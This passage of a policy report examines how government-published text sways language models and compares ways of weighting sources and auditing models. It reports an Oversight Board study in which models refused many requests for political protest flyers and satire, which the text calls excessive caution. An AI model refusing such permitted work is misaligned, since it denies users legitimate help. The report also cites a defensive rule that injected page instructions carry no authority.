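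The models in the article were obsolete by the time it came out, so the team repeated several of the studies on models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The new analysis leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. According to the team's web page *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the results for some models are based on far fewer questions.

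The newer models also complete state media phrases far more often than the older ones. Some of that increase may come from a change of method. According to the notes to *Memorization Evidence*, another of the team's pages, the newer models received an extra instruction to continue the text without comment.

### Home countries and protest flyers

Two other studies found patterns that training data might explain, though neither examined any training data.

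Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, gave six models the questionnaire behind the same press freedom index, with 117 questions on each of 180 countries. Every model rated press freedom lower overall than the human experts did. DeepSeek underrated 71% of the countries and ChatGPT more than 90%.

The models underrated free countries the most. For every 10 points higher that experts scored a country, the models' scores fell a further 2.5 points short. The researchers suspect this is because journalists in free countries report on threats to the press, while censors elsewhere keep such stories out of the training data. If so, this is another information effect, like the one in Brazil. But a model that simply avoided very high and very low scores would produce the same pattern, regardless of its training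 data.

Every model except the French one, Mistral, also rated its developer's home country more favourably than its other ratings would predict. This was true of five of the six models. DeepSeek scored China almost 20 points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale. ChatGPT and Gemini favoured the United States relative to other countries by about 8 and 10 points respectively.

Loaiza's team suspects that biases in the training data and in the later stage, when people score a model's answers, both contribute. Developers in different countries probably train on much of the same web, so the later stage may matter more. But each model has only one home country, so a single odd rating can look like a bias.

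The other study tested what models refuse to write. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Five of the places punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent all the requests in English, from Australia, in March 2026.

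The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that models refused an average of 34% of requests about restrictive places and 14% of the others, though the rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
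| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board says it can't determine the cause. These differences make it hard to blame the web text the companies share, and suggest that each company's own choices matter a great deal. Taiwan also had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, although its people are free to criticise their government, so local speech laws can't be the whole explanation.

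The models' opinions don't look like the product of propaganda either. When the models didn't refuse to answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments. They were also less likely to see good reasons to protest against them, but they usually cited the danger to protesters. A model's stated reasons are unreliable, as the Board warns, but the refusals look more like excessive caution than admiration for Xi Jinping.

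Motive matters when deciding whom to blame. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that neither the *Nature* paper nor the Board's research shows Beijing deliberately manipulating American models (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, *Fortune*). A government that floods the web to persuade its own citizens can influence a model by accident.

### Why free official text is over-represented

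Governments want people to read what they publish, so they usually give it away. A state newspaper doesn't depend on subscribers the way an independent one does, and it often has no paywall. Some independent publishers, by contrast, are suing AI companies for using their articles without payment, and FDD (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says most major established news sites block the programs AI companies use to collect text.

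Copying then widens the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper and a ministry each publish 100 articles about the country's prisons. The newspaper blocks collection of its site, but other sites reprint 10 of its articles in full. The ministry allows collection, and local outlets reprint its articles 200 times. The training data would contain 10 copies of the newspaper's articles and 300 of the ministry's.

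Censorship adds to this by removing the other side. A critical article that an editor was afraid to publish is in nobody's training data.

But an abundance of official text is often useful. In a small study of 41 vaccination schedules, Waight's team also found signs that health authorities influence models. A parent who asks when a child should have a measles vaccination is probably better off with the official schedule than with an average of everything on the web. Official text is a problem on subjects where the government has a reason to mislead.

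### Does this apply to the State Department?

None of this research measures how State Department reports in training data affect a model. It doesn't show that a model trained on them is more favorable to US allies, or even that removing them would change any of its answers.

The reports may have some influence on models because they are free, widely quoted and not protected by American copyright law. They also reuse stock sentences, such as the reassuring one used for both El Salvador and Hungary in the reports on 2024.

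Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and belongs mostly to one country. The State Department clearly meets only the second condition. It has published fewer than 10,000 country reports since the 1970s, and it writes in English, the language in which models perform best. Training data from the English web also includes text from Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, and thousands of articles attacking the State Department.

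The influence is therefore probably weaker than in the Chinese case, at least for countries such as Israel that the English-language press covers heavily. It could be stronger for a small country that few others write about in English. This is a guess, but researchers could test it without training a large model from scratch. They could repeat the Llama experiment, replacing the scripted news with State Department reports and the comparison set with Amnesty's entries on the same countries and years, and then ask each version of the model about El Salvador and Nicaragua.

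### Removing official text or reducing its weight

Deleting the government's websites from the training data is the simplest remedy, but it would achieve little. In the Chinese data, only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter on those sites would miss the other 88%.

It would also delete a lot of unrelated text. The same sites hold 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, most of which don't match anything scripted. Removing them would take out 12.2% of the matching documents, or 0.20 of the 1.64 percentage points, and would shrink the whole collection to 92.36% of its size:

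share of matching text after filtering = (1.64 − 0.20) ÷ (100 − 7.64) = 1.56%

The filter would lower the share of state-coordinated text from 1.64% to about 1.56%. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the researchers' list of government and news sites is incomplete. But the material is widely scattered, and the ten sites with the most matching documents held only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million. Those ten included a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction.

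Applied to State Department reports, a filter like this could make things worse, because it would delete the originals, which name their author, and leave the copies, many of which don't. The model would still learn the department's claims but would be less likely to learn who made them.

A developer could instead search for the text itself, as Waight's team did. State Department text would be easier to find than Chinese state text, because the department publishes its reports openly, while researchers had to work out which Chinese articles followed a script. Most of the Chinese matches share only some passages with a state article, so the developer should remove those passages rather than whole pages. The search would also catch articles that quote the State Department to criticise it, which a developer would want to keep.

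Finding and removing all the propaganda in a training set wouldn't make it neutral, because the material that censors kept out would still be missing. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, although less so than scripted news.

Removing official sources from the training data also removes good evidence. A model trained without the State Department's reports would lack the department's statements against interest, and would be less able to recognise the department's position in other sources.

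Down-weighting is a milder version. A developer can make some documents count for less in the total prediction error that pretraining reduces:

total error = sum over all documents of (weight × error on that document)

A weight of 1 counts a document normally, and a weight of 0 is the same as removing it. For the most heavily affected keyword in the Chinese data, 24% of the documents matched. Giving those documents a weight of one half would cut their share of the total weight to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.76), or about 14%.

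This keeps facts that only the government has published, but the developer still has to find the text first. A single weight also has the same flaw as a single credibility score in retrieval, because it treats an embassy's admission about an ally the same as its excuses for one.

It might be better to count each passage roughly once instead, however many sites reprint it. A developer could do this without deciding which governments to distrust. CulturaX still contained 3.1 million matching documents after duplicates were removed, so developers would need to look for repeated passages as well as duplicate documents. Independent articles would still be missing from the data.

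Developers should decide how to handle official sources in the training data before they train a model. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove a particular influence from a trained model without making the model worse.

### Marking text with its source

A third option is to keep official text at full weight and tell the model where the text came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple way to do this. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document. The model could use the name to predict the document but didn't have to predict the name itself. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work normally without them.

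The method was meant to make training more efficient, and it did. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with the names did as well on ten standard tests as one trained without them on 50% more text. Each experiment was run only once because of the cost, but the gains appeared with several model sizes and three collections of text.

The researchers could also use the addresses to steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, it answered 60.9% of the questions correctly when they were preceded by the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when they were preceded by the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address could also help if it suggested the right kind of site. When the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes during training, they found that the main benefit came from marking which documents belonged together.

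A model trained in this way might be able to describe Salvadoran prisons once when given the State Department's web address and again when given Amnesty's, which would show where the two disagree. Gao's team tested general knowledge, reasoning and offensive language, but nothing political.

An address also doesn't show whether a source is reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn this from training. They trained language models on definitions of made-up names, each preceded by one of two meaningless tags. Only the definitions with the first tag agreed with other examples in the training data. They then trained the models on new definitions with the same tags, but without examples to check them against. The models relied more on the new definitions with the first tag, and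 this effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

This is encouraging, because a developer wouldn't need to draw up a list of trustworthy governments. But the models learned to trust text that agreed with the rest of their training data, and such text isn't necessarily true. If a government's statements fill most of the web in its language, they will agree with each other, and the government will seem reliable.

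Labeling training text by web address wouldn't identify the source of most of the Chinese matches, because they didn't appear on known government or news sites. A developer would have to trace copied passages and label them with their original author. Labels for State Department reports would also need the edition and country, because the reports' reliability varies with both.

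## What should a model's source-weighting policy say?

Labels can help a model associate claims with their sources, but its developer still has to decide how the model should use that information. A source-weighting policy is a stated rule for how much a model relies on different sources. Developers have roughly five to choose from: defer to official sources, treat all sources alike, follow a fixed list of ratings, exclude biased sources, or set the weight separately for each claim.

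Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether El Salvador's prisons were abusive in 2024, and the chatbot retrieves the State Department's reports on 2023 and 2024 and Amnesty International's entry on 2024. The table shows the answer each policy would probably produce. The fixed list, which is invented, rates the department "reliable" and Amnesty "reliable, but name it".

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Defer to official sources | No. There were no credible reports of significant human rights abuses in El Salvador in 2024. |
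| Treat all sources alike | Sources disagree. Amnesty International reported torture and inhumane prison conditions, while the US State Department found no credible reports of significant abuses. |
| Follow a fixed list | There were no credible reports of significant abuses in 2024, although Amnesty International, a campaign group, alleges torture and inhumane conditions. |
| Exclude biased sources | Yes. Amnesty International reported torture and inhumane prison conditions in 2024. |
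| Set the weight by the claim | Very probably. Amnesty International reported torture and inhumane conditions, and a year earlier the US State Department itself called the prisons life-threatening. The department now reports no credible evidence of significant abuses, but El Salvador had agreed to imprison people deported from the United States before that report came out. |

### Deferring to official sources

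Deferring to official sources is a better policy than the answer it produces on El Salvador suggests. Most official documents cover subjects such as passport fees, rainfall and school holidays, where officials had no reason to slant the facts. Governments also gather information through embassies, inspectors and registries that nobody else can match. A model that defers to them is hard to fool with a fringe website, and its developer never has to judge a government.

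But under a policy of deference, a government can change a chatbot's answer by editing one sentence. A deferential model would describe Salvadoran prisons as life-threatening in 2023 and report nothing significant in 2024, even though the State Department also wrote that the situation had not changed significantly.

It is also unclear which government the model should defer to. El Salvador's ministries publish official documents, and Russia's publish them about the war in Ukraine. A developer that limits deference to democracies, or to its own government, is already rating sources and needs a reason for the ratings.

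Deferring to a government makes sense when it has no stake in the answer, or when its own statement determines the answer. The State Department is the best source for what a US visa costs. It is also the best source for the official US position on El Salvador, which is a different question from what happens in the prisons there.

### Treating all sources alike

A developer who treats all sources alike can't be accused of favouritism. An unknown witness is sometimes right when a ministry is wrong, and a model that ignores who made a claim has to assess it on the evidence.

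Judging a claim without considering its source works for a mathematical proof, which a reader can check without knowing who wrote it, but it works badly for claims about a prison the model can't visit. Two conflicting accounts of the same cell block may look equally plausible, and the model then has to rely on something else, such as how often each account appears. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, every model stopped favoring the government's record when a conflicting social media version appeared twice. A policy of ignoring sources would benefit anyone who can publish the same claim on many websites.

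A model can avoid false balance by naming both sides of a disagreement and then saying which account the evidence supports, and how strongly. If it stops at "sources disagree", a reader may conclude that the chance of abuse is about 50%, though nothing in the documents supports that figure. If a blogger with no data disputes the measles vaccination schedule, the model should say that the blogger is wrong.

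Leaving out the weaker side would also cause problems. For example, a Salvadoran asylum seeker who hears only about Amnesty's findings will be unprepared when a government lawyer presents the State Department's report.

### Keeping a fixed list of ratings

With a published list of source grades, users can look up why the model trusted one source over another, and a publisher can contest its grade. Outsiders can also predict what the model should do, which makes the policy easy to test. Wikipedia's editors have maintained such a list through years of argument.

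A single grade for a source has the same problem as credibility scores in retrieval, because it covers claims of very different quality. If the policy grades the department "reliable", the model states the department's denial about El Salvador as a fact and Amnesty's findings as an allegation. A lower grade would also make the model doubt the department's account of torture in Saudi Arabia.

A developer could split the rating by subject, as Wikipedia's editors do for China's Xinhua. The State Department's latest edition covers 198 countries and territories, so with ten subjects the list would need 1,980 ratings for that edition alone. Those ratings still wouldn't distinguish a claim that helps the department from one that embarrasses it.

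A short list is still a useful starting point. It can record whether a publisher checks its facts, corrects its mistakes or has been caught inventing stories, and those habits change slowly.

### Excluding biased sources

Averaging doesn't remove a bias, so some developers may prefer to exclude the source. This is sensible for an outlet that fabricates stories, because checking each story takes more effort than the occasional true one is worth. Excluding the State Department also gives a roughly correct answer on El Salvador.

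But it achieves this by discarding too much. The model loses the department's own description of the prisons in 2023, which is some of the best evidence against its later denial. It also loses the department's statements against interest, as it would if official text were removed from the training data.

Another objection is that NGOs would gain a privilege they haven't earned. This is a strong objection to excluding sources for bias. If a measurable lean is enough to disqualify a source, Amnesty's choice of countries would disqualify it too, and the model would have no sources left on Salvadoran prisons. If the rule applies only to governments, campaign groups become the only authority on the governments they campaign against.

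Setting the weight by the claim avoids this because the model applies the same tests to every author. A campaign group can raise money with bad news, so a model should discount a vague allegation from Amnesty and give extra weight when Amnesty reports that a government has improved. The discount should be modest, since the best available study found that Amnesty rarely exaggerates.

A model can also check how much its answer depends on an NGO by leaving the NGO out. Without Amnesty, the evidence on El Salvador is the department's harsh description of 2023, its statement that little had changed, and its denial. The answer would weaken only from "very probably" to "probably".

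### Setting the weight by the claim

Under this policy, the model asks five questions about a State Department claim before deciding how much to rely on it, rather than giving the department a single weight.

| What the model asks | The department's denial about El Salvador |
|---|---|
| Did the author have a reason to prefer this claim? | Yes. El Salvador was holding prisoners for the US government. |
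| Does the text assert something, or leave it out? | It asserts that there were no credible reports of significant abuses. It leaves out prison conditions. |
| Which edition is it? | The first since editors cut about two thirds of the content. |
| Did anyone else gather the same facts independently? | Amnesty reported the opposite, as the department had a year before. |
| Does the author show the evidence? | The summary states a conclusion without explaining which allegations officials examined. |

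The author's interest matters most, and a model can easily mishandle it. A motive weakens a claim as evidence without making it false. The department's average lean is small, so a model shouldn't discount every sentence the department publishes. But a stake in a particular country, such as a deportation agreement, justifies a larger discount.

An invented calculation shows how much can depend on this. Start with even odds that the prisons were abusive, and suppose that Amnesty would be four times as likely to make its allegations if they were. The odds are now 4 to 1. A model might take the department for a disinterested expert that would deny abuse 95% of the time when there was none and 10% of the time when there was. If the two publishers make their errors independently, the odds after the denial are:

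4 × (0.10 ÷ 0.95) = 0.42, or a probability of about 30%

If the department would instead deny abuse by a friendly government 80% of the time even when it was real, the result is:

4 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95) = 3.37, or a probability of about 77%

The documents are the same in both cases, but the model would answer "probably not" in one and "probably" in the other.

The model also has to distinguish between what the department omits and what it denies. The report on 2024 doesn't mention poor prison conditions in El Salvador, and a model shouldn't restate that omission as "the department found the conditions acceptable".

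Officials produced the reports on 2024 under new instructions, so the model should rely less on that edition alone and compare it with the previous one. It should also check whether the department's report on 2023 drew on some of the same Salvadoran groups as Amnesty, because their agreement would then be weaker evidence.

The last question in the table, about evidence, lets a distrusted author earn trust. If an embassy writes that officers visited two named prisons in March, saw the medical records and interviewed forty inmates in private, others can check much of that, so the embassy's motives matter less. A denial can be just as specific if officials list the main allegations and explain why they rejected each one.

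A model should give details the most weight when someone outside the source could have caught a false one, because a liar can invent dates and cell numbers. Missing detail isn't always suspicious, since both embassies and NGOs leave out names to protect witnesses.

### Whose politics decide what counts as an interest?

Somebody has to decide that the State Department had an interest in El Salvador's reputation. Critics will object that developers would impose their own politics when making such decisions, and they are partly right. Staff who dislike a president will see his motives more easily than his opponents' motives. Their model might then treat every official statement as spin when one party is in power and as expertise when the other is.

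Switching to another policy doesn't avoid the problem. Deferring to official sources favours whoever is in office, and both exclusion and a fixed list require someone to decide how to classify each publisher. Even treating all sources alike favours whoever publishes most.

A developer can still limit the damage. The policy should count only interests that anyone can look up, such as an agreement between two governments, an aid programme, a war, an election or a lawsuit. It shouldn't let the model infer motives from an author's general ideology. It shouldn't name particular countries. If Venezuela paid a neighbour to hold its deportees and then praised that neighbour's prisons, the model should discount the praise just as it discounts the State Department's. The model's answer should mention the interest when it affects the conclusion, so that a user who thinks it's irrelevant can disagree.

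A clever reader can explain away almost any claim by finding a motive for it. Such a reader could dismiss the department's criticism of an enemy as propaganda and its criticism of a friend as a bid for leverage in a trade negotiation. The model should therefore write down the author's likely interest before it reads the claim, so that it can't choose a motive to suit the conclusion it already leans towards. For example, it could note that the US government benefits from a good reputation for Salvadoran prisons before it opens the report.

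Weighting a source according to the claim it makes also has problems unrelated to politics. It takes several searches and some knowledge of diplomacy, so a small model working from one passage will have to guess. Some models appear to give less weight to statements that are unexpected from their source, which would make them distrust the admissions that deserve the most trust. A model that can't make these checks should just name the publisher and say that it has only one account.

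Despite these problems, this policy is the best of the five because it is the only one that lets a model make sensible use of both the department's account of Saudi torture and its denial about El Salvador. A model can also combine it with parts of the others by deferring on visa fees, keeping a short list of known fabricators, and saving the five questions for claims where the author has something to gain or lose.

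### When a claim has lost its source

All of this assumes that the model can identify who made a claim, but it may not be able to do so for claims it learned in pretraining.

The policy would therefore have to begin with how developers prepare the text. Besides labelling official text and counting copies once, developers should require any text they generate to keep the original's attributions, which takes little effort. They sometimes use one model to paraphrase documents for training another, and a paraphrase can easily drop the words "according to the State Department".

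The later stages of training also matter, because people or other models grade the model's answers, often against a reference answer. If whoever wrote the reference answers copied them from official reports, the model will learn to defer to official sources, whatever the published policy is. Graders can also train the model not to defer automatically. They could show it the same passage in a case where the author benefits and in one where the author doesn't, and reward it for relying on the passage more in the second case. They should also include cases where the self-interested source is right, or the model will learn to distrust such sources even then.

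After training, a model will still retain many claims without their sources. This is harmless for most facts, such as the capital of France, but not for contested claims about a government's conduct. If the model can search, it should look for who made such a claim. If it can't, it should express less confidence and give the period its training data covers. Asked about El Salvador's prisons, it might answer that reports on years up to 2023 described torture, and that it can't confirm what later reports found.

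### What developers have published about sources

Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current edition in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. It is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

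The edition also keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*). Hagar found that a stored note about a user's favourite publisher strongly affects which sources a model cites. Choosing sources this way could count as guessing a viewpoint, but it could also count as respecting a preference, since under the edition's new subsection on context, the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people prefer. A source-weighting policy should settle this by letting preferences affect which articles the model recommends, but not how reliable it judges them to be.

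The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The older text is therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking. In the edition of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) included several rules that affect how a model handles sources:

- Web pages and other retrieved text have no authority to give the model orders. A page that tells the model to ignore its instructions should have no effect.
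- By default, the model shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding.
- Where there is no valid opposing perspective, the model should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". It also shouldn't dodge a subject because it is sensitive. OpenAI gives the example of a question about Tiananmen Square, and faults an answer that describes the square's monuments and leaves out the massacre of 1989.
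- Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default of objectivity, and their users may not know about it.

The rule on retrieved text stops a model from obeying instructions on the State Department's website, but it doesn't limit how much the model believes of what the site says. The rule on withholding information is more useful, because an answer that repeated the department's denial and deliberately left out Amnesty's findings would probably break it. A model can apply the rule on false neutrality only after deciding whether the department's position is a valid perspective, which is the question in dispute.

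Companies can override a model's objectivity, so one could build an asylum tool whose answers always agree with the State Department. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but a user might still mistake the tool's answers for neutral ones.

OpenAI also revised the Spec in between, with an August 18, 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). That would help with a question like "Why did El Salvador's prisons stop being abusive in 2024?", as long as the model doubts the premise.

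None of these rules covers cases where a government's report contradicts an NGO's. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. The two accounts of El Salvador would make a better example than most, because a model could be honest about what it had read and still rely on the wrong report.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it plays a large part in training them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A developer following Anthropic's approach might teach source weighting by explaining why an admission deserves more trust than a boast, while one following OpenAI's might write the five questions down as a default. An explanation may help a model more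 in unforeseen cases, but outsiders can check a rule more easily.

A published document may also leave out much of what decides which sources a model uses. Search software ranks the results, and developers can add instructions that users never see. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 edition that the public version might not include every detail. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents, and they offer some. A page on sources would be a reasonable addition to any such document.

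### What the US government asks of vendors

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the order aims to keep federal agencies from buying language models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and that it counts diversity, equity and inclusion among these.

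The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers unless the user asked for those judgements or can readily see them.

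The White House budget office's December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to write these principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on to its buyers in a letter that May. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

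Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can also request:

- what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy
- the hidden instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
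- the results and methods of the vendor's own tests for bias
- features that make the model cite its sources
- any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations

A developer might put a source-weighting policy in the hidden instructions, so an agency could ask to see it. But Vought's memo doesn't tell vendors how to rank sources or require a model to accept the government's own reports as true. The rules also cover only what agencies buy and don't regulate what a chatbot tells the public.

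In theory, setting a source's weight according to the claim fits both principles well. A model that explains why the accounts of El Salvador conflict acknowledges contradictory information. If it also states the interest behind each account, the user can easily see the judgement it made.

One objection is that governments would punish vendors whose models give official sources a low rating. The threat is credible. Vought advises agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that companies' federal contracts could be at risk. An official who sees a chatbot doubt the State Department might call that an ideological judgement, and the vendor would have to decide whether to dispute this and risk losing the contract.

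Setting the weight by the claim makes the policy easier to defend, because the developer never publishes a low grade for the State Department. The developer can point out that its model gives the department's claims about Saudi Arabia high weight, and that the same five questions apply to Amnesty and to China's foreign ministry. This won't satisfy an official who wants a friendlier answer. Other governments can also apply pressure, such as by blocking a product, and no wording of the policy would remove that risk.

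A developer under pressure to soften its policy would do less harm by giving the agency a separately configured version than by quietly softening the policy for everyone. The memo already mentions instructions that customers can add to a model's own. It lets agencies ask vendors about changes made for foreign regulators, but it doesn't require vendors to tell the public about changes made for an American agency. In a good source-weighting policy, the developer would therefore promise to disclose any change that a government, including its own, asked for in how the model treats sources.

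## How could a source-weighting policy be audited?

A developer could publish a sensible source-weighting policy and release a model that doesn't follow it, perhaps without knowing. To check for this, an auditor needs the written policy, a set of test questions, and enough access to the model to ask them.

The written policy determines what counts as a failure. Suppose a model accepts the State Department's account over Amnesty International's 60% of the time. That rate is too high if the developer promised to treat all sources alike, but too low if it promised to defer to official sources. Before testing, the auditor should turn the policy into predictions, such as "the model will rely less on this denial when it carries the State Department's name", and publish them. Otherwise the auditor could interpret the policy to fit the results.

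The pass marks in the five tests below apply to a policy that sets a source's weight according to the claim being assessed. Other policies would need different pass marks.

### Swapping the names on real passages

In a label-swap test, the auditor collects short passages from real reports, such as the State Department's denial about El Salvador and its account of torture in Saudi Arabia, and deletes phrases that reveal the author, such as "embassy officers". The model then reads each passage under the State Department's name, under Amnesty's, and under the name of a publisher with no stake in the country. Each time, it estimates how likely the claim is to be true. The third publisher serves as the baseline, instead of a passage with no name, because models give extra weight to almost any named source.

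| Passage | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Denial of abuse by a US partner | Moves the estimate less under the State Department's name than under the disinterested publisher's |
| Admission of abuse by a US partner | Moves it at least as much under the State Department's name |
| Price of a US visa | Moves it most under the State Department's name |

A model will fail on the first passage if it always treats the department as reliable, and on the other two if it always treats the department as unreliable.

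Schuster and colleagues measured shifts like these by reading the probability of each answer from the model, but these probabilities may not be available for a commercial chatbot. An auditor can instead ask the same yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. If the model's true rate of "yes" answers is 50%, a sample of 100 will usually show a rate between 40% and 60%, so detecting a small effect takes several hundred answers. Schuster's team also used a stricter threshold for significance because they made many comparisons. An auditor who tests twenty source names at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm.

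The main weakness is that the model may have seen the passages in training. Schuster's team avoided this by inventing their facts, and they put every record in the same table format so that writing style couldn't affect the results. A model trained on the department's words may still treat them as the department's when they appear under Amnesty's name. The auditor could ask the model to guess who wrote each passage and drop the ones it gets right, but those will often be the famous passages that people ask about. Because the auditor supplies the passages, a pass also doesn't show that the model's search software would have found them.

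### Cases where the State Department and Amnesty disagree

In a disagreement test, the auditor leaves the publishers' real names in place and records which publisher the model sides with. The cases come from the Political Terror Scale, whose State Department scores (PTS-S) and Amnesty scores (PTS-A) differ in about 42% of 4,853 country-years, or roughly 2,040. For each case, the auditor gives the model both publishers' entries and the definitions of the five levels, then asks it to pick the level that best fits the country that year. The auditor counts an answer that matches PTS-S as siding with the State Department and one that matches PTS-A as siding with Amnesty, and reports any other answers separately.

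A model with no preference would side with the department in 50% of cases. The number of independent cases needed to detect a shift to 60% is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting shifts in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real shift of this size.

Cases from the same country aren't independent. For example, the reports on Turkey for 1985 and 1986 describe many of the same prisons. If the auditor takes m cases from each country and the model's answers within a country have correlation ρ, the required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five cases per country and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the auditor needs about 427 cases from 86 countries. Taking one case per country would avoid the problem, but the data cover only 178 countries,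 fewer than the 194 cases required.

Amnesty is the harsher publisher in about 60% of the disagreements, so a model that always picked the worse score, regardless of publisher, would side with Amnesty about 60% of the time. This effect is as large as the shift the auditor is trying to detect. The auditor should therefore use equal numbers of cases in which each publisher is harsher.

A single overall percentage also can't show whether a model's lean is even or political. The table gives how often three invented models side with the State Department.

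| The department's report, compared with Amnesty's | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder on an ally | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| Harsher on an ally | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Milder on an adversary | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Harsher on an adversary | 60% | 75% | 40% |

Model A gives the department slightly more weight than Amnesty in every kind of case, which may be too much deference but doesn't favour any country's allies. Model B gives the department the most weight when the department's account suits American policy, which is a political lean. If the four kinds of case are equally common, both models choose the department's account in 60% of cases about allies and 60% of cases about adversaries, so an auditor who compared only those two averages would miss the difference. Model C passes the audit because it relies on the department more when the department writes against its own interest.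 A developer could correct Model A by lowering the department's weight in every case, but that wouldn't fix Model B.

Finding a political lean takes many more cases, because the auditor has to compare cases where the department's version suits American policy with cases where it doesn't. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 388 independent cases in each group. If the same factor of 2.2 applies, that becomes roughly 850 per group, or 1,700 in total. Only 2,040 cases are available, and many of them concern countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% takes only 97 independent cases per group, or about 214 after the adjustment. A realistic audit could therefore catch Model B but might miss a milder version of it.

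The auditor also has to choose the list of allies before seeing any answers, because UN votes and treaties produce different lists. The test can't show which publisher was right. Coding noise causes some of the one-level disagreements, but excluding them would leave only around 146 cases, which is too few for a test of this size.

### Two editions of the same report

An edition test checks whether a model detects changes in the State Department's reports. The model answers the same questions about a country from the report on 2023, from the report on 2024, and from both together. The questions should cover topics that the department dropped for every country, such as fair trials, and topics on which it reversed itself, such as torture in El Salvador. Immigration lawyers' charts comparing the two editions would be a good source of these topics.

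On trials, a model passes if it explains that the department dropped the subject and doesn't treat the omission as a sign of improvement. On El Salvador, it should mention the reversal and look for other evidence instead of adopting the newer text. The auditor should also run the test on two ordinary editions, such as those covering 2021 and 2022, to see how much the answers change in a normal year.

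A government may have improved between 2023 and 2024, so a more favourable answer isn't always a mistake. To account for this, the auditor can shorten the report on 2023 using the rules that officials applied to the reports on 2024, deleting the same sections and keeping one example of each kind of abuse. The long and short versions then describe the same country in the same year. The model may be less certain after reading the short one, but it shouldn't conclude that the country treats people better.

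This method isolates the effect of shortening, but it doesn't reproduce any favouritism in the real edition. A model that passes on these two editions may still miss changes that officials make later.

### The same question in several languages

Waight and colleagues found that models answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and an auditor can use their method to test answers about other governments. For El Salvador, the auditor would write questions in English, translate them into Spanish and a third language, and have a second translator translate them back to catch changes in meaning. Raters would then judge blind, as in the China study, which answers are more favourable to the Salvadoran government. Questions about another country's prisons would show whether the model is milder in Spanish in general.

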